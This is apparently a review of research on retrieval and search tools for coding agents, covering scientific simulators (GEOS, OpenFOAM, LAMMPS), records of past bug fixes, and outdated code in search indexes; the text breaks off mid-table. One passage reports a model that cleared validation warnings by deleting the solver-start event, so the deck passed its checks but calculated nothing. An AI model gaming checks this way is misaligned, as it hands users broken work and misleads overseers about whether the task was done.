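The most detailed test of keyword search by agents used web pages instead of code. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave agents 830 difficult questions and a collection of 100,195 documents averaging more than 5,000 words each.

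Their agent, Pi-Serini, has three tools. The first runs a BM25 search, stores up to 1,000 results and shows the model excerpts from the top five. The second shows more of the stored results, and the third opens a document a section at a time. The agent has five minutes per question and must stop searching after three and a half. These are the results with GPT-5, where the cost is for all 830 questions:

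| Agent | Search method | Correct answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent | BM25 | 58.3% | $400 |
| Earlier agent | Embeddings | 73.0% | $361 |
| Pi-Serini | BM25 | 74.6% | $95 |

With GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini answered 83.1% correctly.

Changing BM25's settings from the search library's defaults, $k_1$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.4, to $k_1$ = 25 and $b$ = 1 raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82% on a sample of 100 questions. In a document of average length, the tenth occurrence of a word adds less than 2% as much to the score as the first under the defaults, but about 55% as much with $k_1$ = 25. The higher $k_1$ suits long documents, where a word that appears ten times is more likely to be the subject than one that appears once. Setting $b$ to 1 applies the full penalty for document length.

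The results show that earlier tests underestimated BM25, but not that it is as good as embeddings. Hsu and colleagues never ran an embedding search inside Pi-Serini, where it might also have improved, and they chose the BM25 settings using questions from the benchmark.

Agents often failed to open what the search had found. With GPT-5.5, the stored results included 94.7% of the documents needed to answer the questions. The model saw excerpts from 73.6% of them and opened or cited 58.9%. Storing 1,000 results instead of 50 included more of the needed documents, but the model didn't look at any more of them. A longer list of tutorials could have the same problem. Shi and Zhang's agent did slightly better when it had to read the relevant tutorial than when it could choose from a list.

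Two other tests compared the search methods inside the same agents. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) used 116 questions about long chat histories. When the search results went straight into the conversation, `grep` gave more accurate answers than a vector store with every combination of agent and model. The paper limits this conclusion to the kind of questions it studied, which were often about specific dates and personal facts.

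The other test is closer to programming. Xue and colleagues gave an agent 96 coding tasks and one of several search tools, including `grep`, a keyword index and an embedding index, and counted how often it edited exactly the same files as the real change. The rates for the different search tools were within about four percentage points of one another. On 30 of the tasks, the rate ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the language model. They did not run the edited programs, so the test measures only whether the agent found the right files.

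For a system that searches only once, Xue and colleagues still recommend combining BM25 with embeddings. On 539 held-out queries, BM25 scored 0.432, embeddings 0.533 and the combined ranking 0.551. The advantage is smaller for an agent because it can try another word when the first search fails.

### Reviewed cases as examples

An OpenFOAM tutorial is known to run, but nobody has checked whether its settings suit a particular engineering problem. *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes using a team's own reviewed case as the example instead. The paper, by members of the group behind the tutorial-first study, calls this a case bundle. The bundle contains the simulation settings, the scripts for meshing, running and analysing the simulation, and notes from the engineers' review.

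Engineers used GPT-5.5 in Codex to build a bundle for comparing fuel injector designs. They checked the first three shapes, including the mesh, the labels on the inlets and walls, and the final measurements. The agent then turned the procedure into scripts and applied it to 137 more shapes. When something went wrong, such as a lost connection to the remote computer, the agent added the fix to the bundle for later runs.

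All 140 simulations finished and produced the expected output files, but the researchers counted only cases with complete outputs, so a failure rate can't be calculated from this number. They also had four other models use the bundle in a simpler coding agent, giving each model one injector shape. All four succeeded, but DeepSeek V4 Pro needed 145 tool calls, compared with 56 for GPT-5.4. The estimated cost ranged from $0.12 to $2.31 per run.

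The study measured completion, tool calls, tokens and cost. It had no runs without the bundle and did not compare the calculated sprays with experiments, so it can't show how much the bundle improved the results. Fixed scripts also did much of the work on the 137 later shapes. This left the model fewer chances to make a mistake, but the scripts would repeat any error that the engineers had missed in the first three shapes.

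## Retrieval switched on and off inside a coding agent on three simulators

In most of the OpenFOAM tests with coding agents, the tutorials came with other changes, such as new instructions or more repair attempts, so the effect of the tutorials alone is hard to measure. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such effects by making four additions to an existing coding agent, Claude Code, and testing them in different combinations. Their main simulator was GEOS, which models fluids and rock underground. They repeated the experiment on OpenFOAM and on LAMMPS, which simulates the motion of atoms and molecules.

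### Four additions in eight combinations

On GEOS, the additions were:

- **Retrieval:** three tools that search the documentation, the schema and the example files by embedding. The schema is the formal list of the elements and attributes that GEOS accepts.
- **Memory:** a 775-token sheet of GEOS terms that is always in the prompt. A different model wrote it from 18 training tasks.
- **Validator:** a tool the agent can call to check a file against the schema.
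- **Finishing check:** the same test, which runs automatically whenever the agent tries to stop. If there is no valid file, the agent receives the errors and has to continue, up to a set number of times.

The simplest ablation removes one part from the complete system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that this measures what the part contributes when all the others are present. For example, if the finishing check already catches the errors that retrieval would have prevented, retrieval will look useless.

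A factorial design tests combinations instead. Four additions can be on or off in 16 ways, and Ho and colleagues ran eight of them. Retrieval is on in four of the eight, and each of the other additions is on in two of those four and in two of the four without retrieval. The main effect of retrieval is the average score with it minus the average score without it, and this balance makes the separate effects of the other additions cancel out.

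With only half the combinations run, none of the eight adds retrieval alone, and some joint effects cannot be told apart. For example, the scores would look the same whether retrieval worked unusually well with the finishing check or memory worked unusually well with the validator.

With retrieval turned off, the agent could still search the same example files with `find` and `grep`, so the experiment measures what embedding search adds to text search.

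### GEOS and its near-identical names

Engineers use the simulator GEOS to study problems such as storing carbon dioxide in deep rock. They describe each simulation in a deck, which is one or more XML files made of nested elements with named attributes. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) counted about 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes in one version of the schema, which changes between releases.

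Many of the component names are nearly the same. `DruckerPrager`, `ExtendedDruckerPrager`, `DruckerPragerHardening` and `ViscoDruckerPrager` are four different components, and a search for one can easily return another because their descriptions are similar too. Some of the documentation and examples describe older versions of GEOS, and an outdated page may match a request just as well as a current one.

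The names a deck defines must also match across its sections. In one task, gas enters through a box called `source`, and a separate element refers to that box by name. If the agent misspells the name in one place, the simulation still runs, but without the gas source. A schema check cannot detect this because both spellings are valid text.

### The TreeSim score

Ho and colleagues did not run the GEOS decks. They compared each one with a reference deck using TreeSim, a score from 0 to 1. For an element that contains others, the score is

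$$s=0.3\,a+0.7\,c-0.1\,\frac{e}{r+e}$$

Here $a$ is the share of the element's own attributes that match the reference, $r$ is the number of elements inside it in the reference, and $c$ is their average score, counting any missing ones as 0. The last term penalizes $e$ surplus elements. An element with nothing inside it scores $a$. The deck's score is the score of its outermost element.

Suppose the agent matches three of an element's four attributes. In the reference, that element contains two others, and the agent writes one of them perfectly, leaves out the other and adds one that doesn't belong. The score is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.54. An empty or unreadable deck scores 0.

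A deck can score high despite a serious omission. In one run with memory and the validator, the agent copied the structure of a similar example and wrote a deck that scored 0.917. It set the gas content at the outlet but left out the matching setting for water, and the validator accepted the file. A deck can also lose points for a choice that differs from the reference but would work equally well.

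### Retrieval lowered the scores on GEOS

The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, and attempted every task three times with each combination. The first eight rows below are the factorial experiment, and ± gives the standard deviation between runs:

| Additions | 17 easier tasks | 10 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 ± 0.024 | 0.720 ± 0.081 |
| Memory, finishing check | 0.919 ± 0.004 | not run |
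| Memory, validator | 0.921 ± 0.007 | 0.768 ± 0.005 |
| Validator, finishing check | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.781 ± 0.002 |
| Retrieval, memory | 0.885 ± 0.014 | not run |
| Retrieval, finishing check | 0.857 ± 0.045 | not run |
| Retrieval, validator | 0.893 ± 0.033 | not run |
| All four | 0.885 ± 0.008 | not run |
| Memory, validator, finishing check | 0.911 ± 0.018 | 0.783 ± 0.022 |
| The same three, with rewritten instructions | 0.919 ± 0.020 | 0.789 ± 0.012 |

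Retrieval had a main effect of −0.037 on the easier tasks, and every combination with retrieval scored lower than every combination without it. The effect is about four times its standard error, as estimated from the variation between runs. The other three effects were between −0.008 and +0.011, too small to distinguish from chance.

Two of every 51 decks scoring zero instead of about 0.9 would produce a loss of 0.037. But Ho and colleagues published error counts only for combinations without retrieval, so it is unclear whether retrieval ruined a few decks or made many slightly worse.

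One possible reason for the loss is that the agent read fewer complete examples. On the gas-injection task, the agent without the added tools opened about 14 files per run, 11 of them example decks, while versions with the tools opened about four files. A complete deck shows how the names in its different sections fit together, which a retrieved excerpt may not. Ho and colleagues did not test this explanation.

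In earlier runs with weaker models, retrieval raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 0.175 on 35 tasks and MiniMax-M2.7's by 0.115 on 15 tasks. This fits the Python benchmarks, where models that already did well gained the least from retrieved text.

### What improved the harder tasks

In their summary of the harder tasks, Ho and colleagues report that the score rose from 0.720 to 0.789 and the variation between runs fell about 16-fold, but these figures come from different versions of the agent. The version that scored 0.789 had memory, the validator, the finishing check, and instructions that a coding agent had rewritten after studying earlier runs. Its standard deviation was about a seventh of the original. The 16-fold drop matches the version with only memory and the validator, which scored 0.768.

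Neither version had retrieval, so the improvement can't be due to retrieval. The effect of retrieval on the harder tasks is unknown because Ho and colleagues never tested it there.

The schema validator is the most likely cause. Results were steady both when the finishing check was missing and when memory was missing, but every improved version had the validator. No version had the validator alone, so this is not certain.

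Nearly all of the rise to 0.789 came from two tasks. The score for simulating a well in hot, fluid-filled rock rose from 0.355 to 0.761, and the score for simulating sand carried into a fracture rose from 0.541 to 0.825. Gains and losses on the other eight tasks almost cancelled. In the sand task, the original agent produced one unreadable deck in three attempts, and the other two must have averaged about 0.81. That one deck accounts for about 40% of the overall gain and much of the variation in the original agent's scores. Preventing unreadable decks is useful, but three runs are too few to measure how often the agent writes one.

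### How often the agents searched

The agent used the retrieval tools 12 or 13 times per task, so lack of use does not explain why they failed. It called the validator about three times per task when it had one.

An earlier version of the system stored the memory sheet's content in a database that the agent could search. The tool worked, but the agent never used it. Putting the same material in the prompt solved that problem. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* reports a similar result from a pilot on 20 bug-fixing tasks, in which agents seldom used an optional tool that showed which functions call one another.

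Ho and colleagues also removed values from the descriptions of eight tasks and let the agent ask a supervisor for help. The supervisor was another language model that had the full description. The agent asked for help in only two of 64 runs. In the others, it read example decks and copied values from similar simulations. In one task, 15 of the 26 removed values appeared in the other examples. Copying works well when a missing value is a convention, such as the viscosity of water. It is much riskier for a value such as the permeability of the rock at a particular site, because a value from another example may be plausible but wrong.

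### Results on OpenFOAM and LAMMPS

The most useful addition was different on each simulator. These are the main effects, with the maximum score in brackets:

| Addition | GEOS, easier tasks (1) | OpenFOAM (1) | LAMMPS, DeepSeek (10) | LAMMPS, Claude (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | −0.037 | +0.005 | +1.55 | +0.52 |
| Memory | +0.008 | −0.007 | +2.13 | +0.09 |
| Validator | +0.011 | +0.007 | +0.83 | −0.10 |
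| Finishing check | −0.008 | +0.168 | +0.91 | −0.30 |

The OpenFOAM test had 30 tasks, each run once with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The score gave 70% weight to textual similarity to reference files and 30% to coverage, the share of required files that the agent produced. All four combinations with the finishing check scored at least 0.835, and the other four scored at most 0.697.

The agent had produced every required file on all 30 tasks even with no additions, so the check's whole gain must have come from what the files contained. Ho and colleagues conclude instead that the check helped by preventing missing files. The average similarity implied by the scores rose from about 0.55 to 0.79. The check also looked for standard headers and key sections, and adding those would make a file more like the reference. The optional validator applied the same tests but had almost no effect, so it apparently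 mattered that the agent could not ignore the check.

Two other systems, Foam-Agent and MetaOpenFOAM, left required files out of 11 and 20 of the 30 cases, respectively. Neither could run its simulations and repair the errors in this test, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they perform in ordinary use.

A LAMMPS input file is a list of commands that must be in the right order. The test had nine tasks, each run once with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and once with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the scripts from 0 to 10 by comparing them with references. With all four additions, DeepSeek's average score rose from 4.56 to 7.78. Claude's average started at 6.33 and reached 6.89 at best.

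The effect of memory on LAMMPS is less certain than it appears in the table. Every version with any addition had memory, so +2.13 is the difference between having no additions and having some. The sheet also covered ten pitfalls chosen for these tasks. For example, it explained how to set up a particular kind of shear flow and how to measure diffusion, which were two of the nine tasks.

The comparison is fairer for retrieval, because two pairs of versions differ only in whether they had it. With retrieval, DeepSeek gained 0.56 points in one pair and 1.78 in the other, while Claude lost 0.11 and gained 1.11. These results favour retrieval, but individual scores varied a lot. On one melting task, DeepSeek scored 9 with no additions, 4 with memory and retrieval, and 9 with memory, retrieval and the finishing check. Ho and colleagues also don't mention removing example scripts for the test problems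 from the LAMMPS collection, so some of the gain could come from retrieving near-copies of the answers.

### Wrong values and missing parts

Based on the three simulators, Ho and colleagues recommend a finishing check when the agent leaves out whole sections or files, and memory and retrieval when the files are complete but contain wrong values.

The rule is sensible, since a program can easily detect a missing file, while a correct value needs a source. The LAMMPS results give the rule some support. The LAMMPS scripts were nearly always complete, and retrieval seems to have corrected details such as the order of command arguments.

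GEOS does not fit the rule. On the easier tasks, wrong attribute values were the most common error for the agent with no additions, affecting 12 of 51 decks, but retrieval lowered the scores. With memory and the validator, the number of decks with missing sections fell from six to three, without any finishing check. On the harder tasks, the original agent left out sections in four decks and the improved versions in four to seven. These counts are approximate because a language model sorted the errors and assigned one category per deck.

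OpenFOAM doesn't fit it either, because the check greatly improved files that were already there. A better guide may be whether a particular check can detect the error and whether a particular collection contains the right value.

### Valid files for the wrong simulation

Taverniers and colleagues ran their GEOS decks and found that a valid file was little guarantee of an acceptable simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten attempts at each of two carbon dioxide problems with every version of their system. They accepted a simulation only if it finished, passed physical checks and matched the request.

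| Version | Valid files (of 20) | Acceptable simulations (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 | 0 |
| Documentation, example decks and instructions added | 20 | 0 |
| Automatic corrections added | 20 | 0 |
| Starting conditions and well settings calculated by code | 20 | 20 |

The documentation, examples and instructions together made every file valid, but the test did not separate their effects. None of the simulations met the request until ordinary code calculated quantities such as the starting pressure. A schema-based finishing check would have accepted all 20 files in the second row. The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence because the researchers had used the same two problems while developing their code.

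In another problem, the request was to inject 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days and then stop. The model's decks injected 5 or 10 kilograms per second and never stopped. The simulations still passed the mass-conservation test because the amount stored matched the amount injected.

An agent can also satisfy a check by deleting the part that fails. During development, the model rewrote a deck to remove some warnings and deleted the event that started the solver. GEOS then exited without calculating anything. The researchers now limit repairs to small edits and check that the rest of the deck is unchanged.

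Another test used an OpenFOAM heat-transfer case that needs 56 files. The model received a complete working case with the same layout, about as good an example as any search could find. It wrote only about 43 files, and none of five attempts ran. When code filled in the missing files from templates, all five ran.

*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) tested a LAMMPS validator without retrieval. Eight models first wrote 240 scripts for three problems. On the hardest, a high-speed impact between two pieces of metal, only one of 80 scripts was correct. Near-identical names often caused errors, as they did on GEOS. LAMMPS has separate `eam`, `eam/alloy` and `eam/fs` settings for the forces between metal atoms, and nearly a third of the older language models' scripts contained mistakes in the choice of force model.

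The researchers then gave two models a validator that checks the syntax, runs ten steps of the simulation and comes with a guide to common mistakes. Five of six scripts were correct. This is limited evidence that the validator helps, because Claude Opus 4.7 had already solved the two easier problems in all 20 attempts without it. Opus improved only on the impact problem, where it wrote one correct script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the impact simulation 3.3 times too large in each direction, and the validator accepted it. Neither model looked up the LAMMPS documentation, although both could search the web.

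Finishing checks give mixed results in general programming as well. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of check with seven models. Their checks had no schema to test against and only prompted the agent to inspect its work again. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that Ho and colleagues used, the effect ranged from −10.7 to +6.0 points on command-line tasks and from 0 to +10.3 on bug fixes. Having a separate model review the work was better on average, adding 5.9 to 9.5 points on the command-line tasks across the seven models and raising the cost by 13% to 25%.

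### One model selects a document and another explains it

Ho and colleagues' retrieval tools left the agent to interpret the results by itself. A system called Paimon gives it more help. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, describe how it searches the LAMMPS manual:

1. It runs a BM25 search and an embedding search, and merges the rankings with the same kind of formula as Kumar's OpenFOAM system.
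2. GPT-5-mini reads the top four documents and selects one.
3. GPT-5 adds notes to that document on how to apply it to the current task.
4. GPT-5-mini writes the script, using the document and the notes.

Using both searches reduces the chance of missing the right page, and the selecting model can reject a page about a similar command.

Park and colleagues did not measure these advantages separately. Every version in their ablation searched and selected the same way, so the results show only the value of later steps. They generated 100 scripts per task with all but one version, and a language model graded the scripts against a list of requirements. Three experts independently ran and examined 50 scripts, and their verdicts matched the automatic grades every time.

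With the notes, the share of correct scripts rose from 1% to 66% for measuring the movement of lithium ions, from 42% to 72% for heat conduction, and from 0% to 19% for depositing copper on a surface. Some of this gain may come from involving a stronger model, since GPT-5 wrote the notes and GPT-5-mini wrote the scripts.

Adding two GPT-5 reviewers to check each script before it runs raised the results further, to 95% for heat conduction and 34% for copper. With GPT-5.4 in every role, the copper result reached 64%, though that version wrote only 50 scripts.

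Finding the right page was not enough to prevent errors. In the lithium task, the instructions were to remove the overall drift of the system. GPT-5-mini used the `com` (centre of mass) option when measuring the ions' movement, but that option subtracts only the average motion of the selected atoms, which gives a wrong result without an error message. All the failed scripts in the version without notes contained this mistake. In the heat task, the model often left out the required `virial` option, and the reviewers caught the omission by comparing the script with the manual.

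The copper task needed information from two pages. The rule for where new atoms may appear is on the page for the `deposit` command, but a model looking up how to define a region opens the `region` page. The notes could not fix this because GPT-5 saw only one page at a time.

Paimon can also retrieve the record of an earlier successful run as an example. In a longer test, which involved calculating how fast lithium ions move through a battery liquid, Park and colleagues supplied records from runs with a different solvent. The success rate rose from 68.3% to 74.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

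## Past bug fixes as examples

A coding agent that works on a bug leaves a record of the files it opened, the edits it tried and the test results. A team can store these records and search them for examples. Similar solved contest problems rarely helped models, but a past fix can come from the same project as the new bug and show how that project's code fits together. In February 2026, *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues) tested whether such records help an agent with a related bug.

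### How the tasks were paired

The benchmark starts from 1,100 existing SWE-bench tasks from 51 repositories in nine programming languages. Zhu and colleagues found related tasks by following developers' GitHub links between issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes). For example, one issue may mention another, or one pull request may resolve two issues. They checked the links by hand and then searched the new tasks for further links. This gave 376 related tasks. A smaller Python version has 300 original tasks and 99 related ones.

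Some of the pairs are too closely related for a fair test. According to the published counts, at least 113 of the 376 related tasks share a pull request with their partner, so one human-written change fixed both. A record of the first fix could contain much of the answer to the second. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *MemDev-Bench* that the benchmark does not require the record to come from an earlier issue, so it could describe a fix that had not been written when a real developer would have needed it.

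### What a record contains

Zhu and colleagues created the records by running Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 1,100 original tasks. A full trace, which includes the agent's commands, file searches and intermediate reasoning, averages about 25,600 tokens. A summary, which is the agent's closing description of its work, averages 217 tokens. The researchers kept the records of failed attempts because real projects also contain partial and abandoned fixes.

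In a trace described by Chen, Liu and colleagues, an agent had to add an option to `xarray.where`, a function in a data-processing library, to control whether it keeps metadata such as units. The agent's first edit also made some existing methods drop metadata by default. A test failed, the agent corrected the default, and all five tests passed. A summary of this trace might mention only the corrected version and leave out the faulty edit.

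### Solve rates, time and cost

Zhu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 once on each of the 99 Python tasks in every condition:

| Record available | Solved (of 99) | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 6.37 | $0.79 |
| Full traces, agent chooses | 26 | 6.78 | $0.98 |
| Right full trace supplied | 27 | 5.95 | $0.77 |
| Summaries, agent chooses | 22 | 6.28 | $0.91 |
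| Right summary supplied | 34 | 6.66 | $0.85 |
| Mem0 | 24 | 4.72 | $0.62 |
| OpenViking | 29 | 4.20 | $0.53 |
| Supermemory | 30 | 5.04 | $0.58 |

The last three rows show retrieval systems that turn the traces into shorter entries and search them by meaning. These systems made the agent faster and cheaper, but the times don't include building the database. OpenViking took 570 minutes to process the 300 traces, longer than the agent then spent on all 99 tasks.

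The right summary led to eight more solutions, while the right full trace led to only one more. The summary slightly increased average time and cost on these tasks.

The researchers also gave the right summaries to five models on all 376 related tasks. Every model solved more of them, at lower cost. Qwen3.5-plus gained the most, from 61 to 81, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 74 to 88. GPT-5.3 Codex, the strongest model without records, went only from 85 to 90. These results are for perfect retrieval, and the pairs that share a pull request may account for some of the gains.

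### A repeat without the gain

*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in October 2026 on the same 99 tasks, also with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but in a different agent program. The agent solved 23 tasks with the right summary and 23 without any record. In three runs without records, it solved 23, 26 and 25, so a difference of a few tasks means little. The original gain of eight tasks is larger, but it came from a single run and may depend on the agent program.

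The researchers then rewrote each record as a document of about 270 tokens with four parts: where the bug was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it tested the fix. The agent solved 80 tasks in 297 attempts when given the document their search retrieved, compared with 74 without records. In another version, the agent also saw the old edits for one turn, but only after its work had failed a test or other check, not counting tests it had written itself. With this version, it solved 82 tasks. The difference between 74 and 82 could easily be chance (p = 0.22), though this version also cut the cost by 17%.

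Stronger models solved fewer tasks with the same documents than without them. In single runs, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47 solved tasks to 39 and Claude Sonnet 5 from 52 to 50, while the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 20 to 24. Search errors don't fully explain the losses, because Opus 4.8 solved only 42 when it received a document about the right record. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues suggest that the document distracts a model that would have found the bug by itself.

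### Wrong records and wrong steps

When the agent chose its own records, it found the right one for only 18% of tasks when searching full traces and 36% when searching summaries. The retrieval systems included the right record in their results for between 39% (Mem0) and 73% (LangMem) of tasks. Zhu and colleagues give no solve rate for LangMem.

A wrong record isn't always harmful. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues supplied an unrelated summary for every task, and the agent still solved 23. It used only 3% of the file and function names in those summaries, so it apparently ignored them. A record that looks relevant but isn't may do more harm, because the agent has less reason to ignore it.

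An agent can also fail after a successful search. Zhu and colleagues warn that it can follow the right trace into steps that the earlier agent later had to correct. In the `xarray` case, an agent that copied the first edit would break the default behaviour again. This could partly explain why the right full trace helped less than the right summary, but the trace was also more than 100 times longer. The researchers did not count how often agents repeated earlier mistakes.

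Chen, Liu and colleagues studied in more detail how past fixes mislead an agent. Their benchmark uses only earlier tasks from the same repository, and people checked which ones were related and removed any that gave away the solution. They tested five retrieval systems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code and blocked the agent from looking up answers online. Without that restriction, it often found the original fix and solved 93% of the tasks instead of 73%.

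On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, records of related work raised the average solve rate from 35.3% to 39.9%, or to 38.8% when the database also held unrelated work. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, the rate was 94.0% without records, 94.9% with related records and 93.5% with both related and unrelated records. These three rates are too close to show a real difference.

The researchers then read the failed attempts on 76 tasks that the agent had solved every time without records. In 115 attempts, about 3% of the roughly 3,400 that the study design implies, a record had visibly led to the wrong decision. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, sometimes after it had found the right files. It also used fixes whose assumptions no longer held, changed more code than necessary, or kept an edit despite evidence against it. Models similarly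 copied arguments from mismatched documentation examples, but this agent could run tests and still didn't always recover.

In *From Knowledge to Noise*, Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze (2025) gave a GPT-4o agent lessons from past fixes, and its success rate on 45 tasks fell from 42% to 31%. Even one word in a lesson may change what an agent does. In one case, a lesson contained the word "clean", and the agent investigated a function called `clean` instead of the faulty `to_python`. It solved the task when the researchers removed the lesson. In another, they restored a correct solution by adding the meaningless line "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA". They think the capital letters made the agent more likely to search for a constant with a capitalised name, but almost any change to the prompt might have had the same effect.

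Stored lessons can also be wrong from the start. *ReasoningBank* stores short lessons from an agent's past runs and relies on a language model to judge whether each run succeeded. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that on web shopping tasks, more than half of the lessons labelled as successes came from runs that had failed. Linking each lesson to the run it came from lets the agent check it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), this gave better results than the same lessons without links, although a link does not guarantee that the lesson is correct.

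### One retrieved review or several

Most of these tests varied the content of a record, but the number of records may matter too. The clearest test comes from code review, where a model writes comments on code rather than code. In *When More Retrieval Hurts*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built RARe, a system that searches past reviews and puts the closest ones into the prompt. They tested it in November 2025 on two datasets, one with nine programming languages and one with only Java.

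These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B on BLEU-4, which measures how much the wording overlaps with the human reviewer's comment:

| Reviews in the prompt | Nine languages | Java |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.84 | 5.12 |
| Random | 11.29 | 10.88 |
| Closest one | 12.32 | 12.96 |
| Closest three | 11.76 | 11.74 |
| Closest five | 10.81 | 10.80 |

Retrieving one review worked best on both datasets, and retrieving five scored slightly lower than random selection. Randomly selected reviews also gave most of the gain over no retrieval, so the examples probably helped mainly by showing the model how short and direct a review should be.

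Meng and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. Several retrieved reviews may make the same point, which uses up space without adding information. They may also conflict on what to criticise and in what tone. For example, if one past review asks for a missing check and another asks for shorter code, the model may mix the two or raise a point that does not apply. RARe's prompt may make this worse because it includes the old reviews without the code they were about, which leaves the model without the context for each comment. The researchers did not test whether adding the code would help.

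The overlap score is also a poor measure of a review's usefulness. In one example, the human reviewer questioned whether a `synchronized` block was necessary. A generated comment that correctly called the block unnecessary scored about half as much as an output that just repeated the code. Two experts also rated 100 outputs per dataset. With retrieval, useful comments rose from 12 to 45 on the first dataset and from 15 to 55 on the second. But the experts did not compare one example with three or five, so the evidence that extra reviews hurt comes only from the overlap scores.

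Training can evidently teach a model to use several retrieved examples, even if they make an untrained model's output worse. In *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation*, Hong and Baik (2025) trained models to write reviews with retrieved examples in the prompt. On the same Java dataset, these models produced exact matches to the human comments more often than models trained without retrieval, and they performed better with more retrieved examples.

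### The number of examples

The best number has varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Numbers tested | Best number |
|---|---|---|
| Web shopping, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Smart contracts in Solidity | 1 to 4 | 2 or 3, depending on the model |
| Translation between programming languages | 0, 5, 25, 125, 625 | 5 to 25 |

The shopping result comes from *ReasoningBank* (2025). The agent succeeded on 39.0% of tasks with no stored experience, 49.7% with one and 44.4% with four, so four helped less than one. In *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5 did best with two examples, while the weaker CodeLlama benefited from a third.

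*When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues, 2025) used random examples in its translation test, so it shows the effect of adding examples without good retrieval. The share of Gemini 1.5 Flash's translations that compiled rose from 53.8% with no examples to 61.8% with 25, then fell as more were added. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, going from 25 to 625 examples multiplied the cost by more than 21.

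A system that always retrieves the same number of examples should therefore be tested on its own tasks and model, including with no examples, since Claude Opus 4.8 did better on the bug fixes with none than with one. The choice of examples can also matter when the number stays the same. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) reports that models repaired more security flaws when a better search chose the three past fixes they received.

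If a system always shows the agent the same number of records, a low number may leave out the right record and a high one may add irrelevant ones. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, OpenViking's first result was the right record for 38% of the 99 tasks, and its first three results included it for 52%. Showing three results instead of one would therefore add the right record on 13 tasks, but on the 48 tasks where none of the three matched, it would only add more text from the wrong records. The researchers suggest letting the agent decide how many records it needs.

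Another option is to retrieve several records and show only one. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues retrieved five candidates for each task and had a language model choose one. The five included the right record for 79% of tasks, and the model chose it for 69% of all tasks. The embedding search's first result was right for 63%. They did not test whether showing all five would have fixed more bugs.

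## Databases that hold outdated or insecure code

A search score measures how closely a text resembles the request, and outdated or insecure code can resemble it as closely as good code does. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two functions that convert TensorFlow data to floating-point numbers. The only difference is that one calls `tf.to_float(x)`, which TensorFlow has deprecated (marked as obsolete), and the other calls its replacement, `tf.cast(x, tf.float32)`. In another pair, both functions create encryption keys, but one defaults to 1,024 bits, which is no longer secure, and the other to 2,048 bits, the accepted minimum. A plain-language request would match both functions in either pair about equally well.

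Outdated tutorials, like some of the older GEOS pages, can also be harder to spot than the small errors that Chen and colleagues planted in documentation. Their descriptions, parameter lists and examples all agree, so the model has no correct part to compare with the wrong one.

### Writing code for a stated version

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write code for a particular version of a library. It has 328 Python problems on 26 libraries, each based on a change between versions released from 2014 to 2023. The prompt names the version, and hidden tests run the program with that version installed. Most of the models had probably seen these versions in training, so the main difficulty was using the right one.

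For the retrieval test, the researchers stored 536 pages of version-specific documentation, and an embedding search added the three closest pages to the prompt. In a separate test without documentation, a model whose program had failed saw the error from a short visible test and tried again. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | No help | Three retrieved pages | Error message, no pages |
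|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 52.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2 | 48.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.2 | 43.3 | 60.4 |

With documentation, GPT-4.1 solved about 33 more problems, while GPT-4o solved only about 10 more. The search found about half of the right pages, even though every page in the database was needed for some problem. Pages for different versions of the same function may have been hard to tell apart, but Misra and colleagues did not test this.

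The error messages helped every model in the table more than the documentation did. However, the visible tests checked the behaviour that had changed, so a programmer without such a test would get less help from running the code.

One problem asks for a violin plot, a chart that shows how values are distributed, with the bandwidth (the amount of smoothing) scaled to 1.5. The required library is seaborn 0.13.0, which deprecated the argument `bw` in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. A tutorial for each version would probably lead the model to a different call:

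| Tutorial written for | Likely call |
|---|---|
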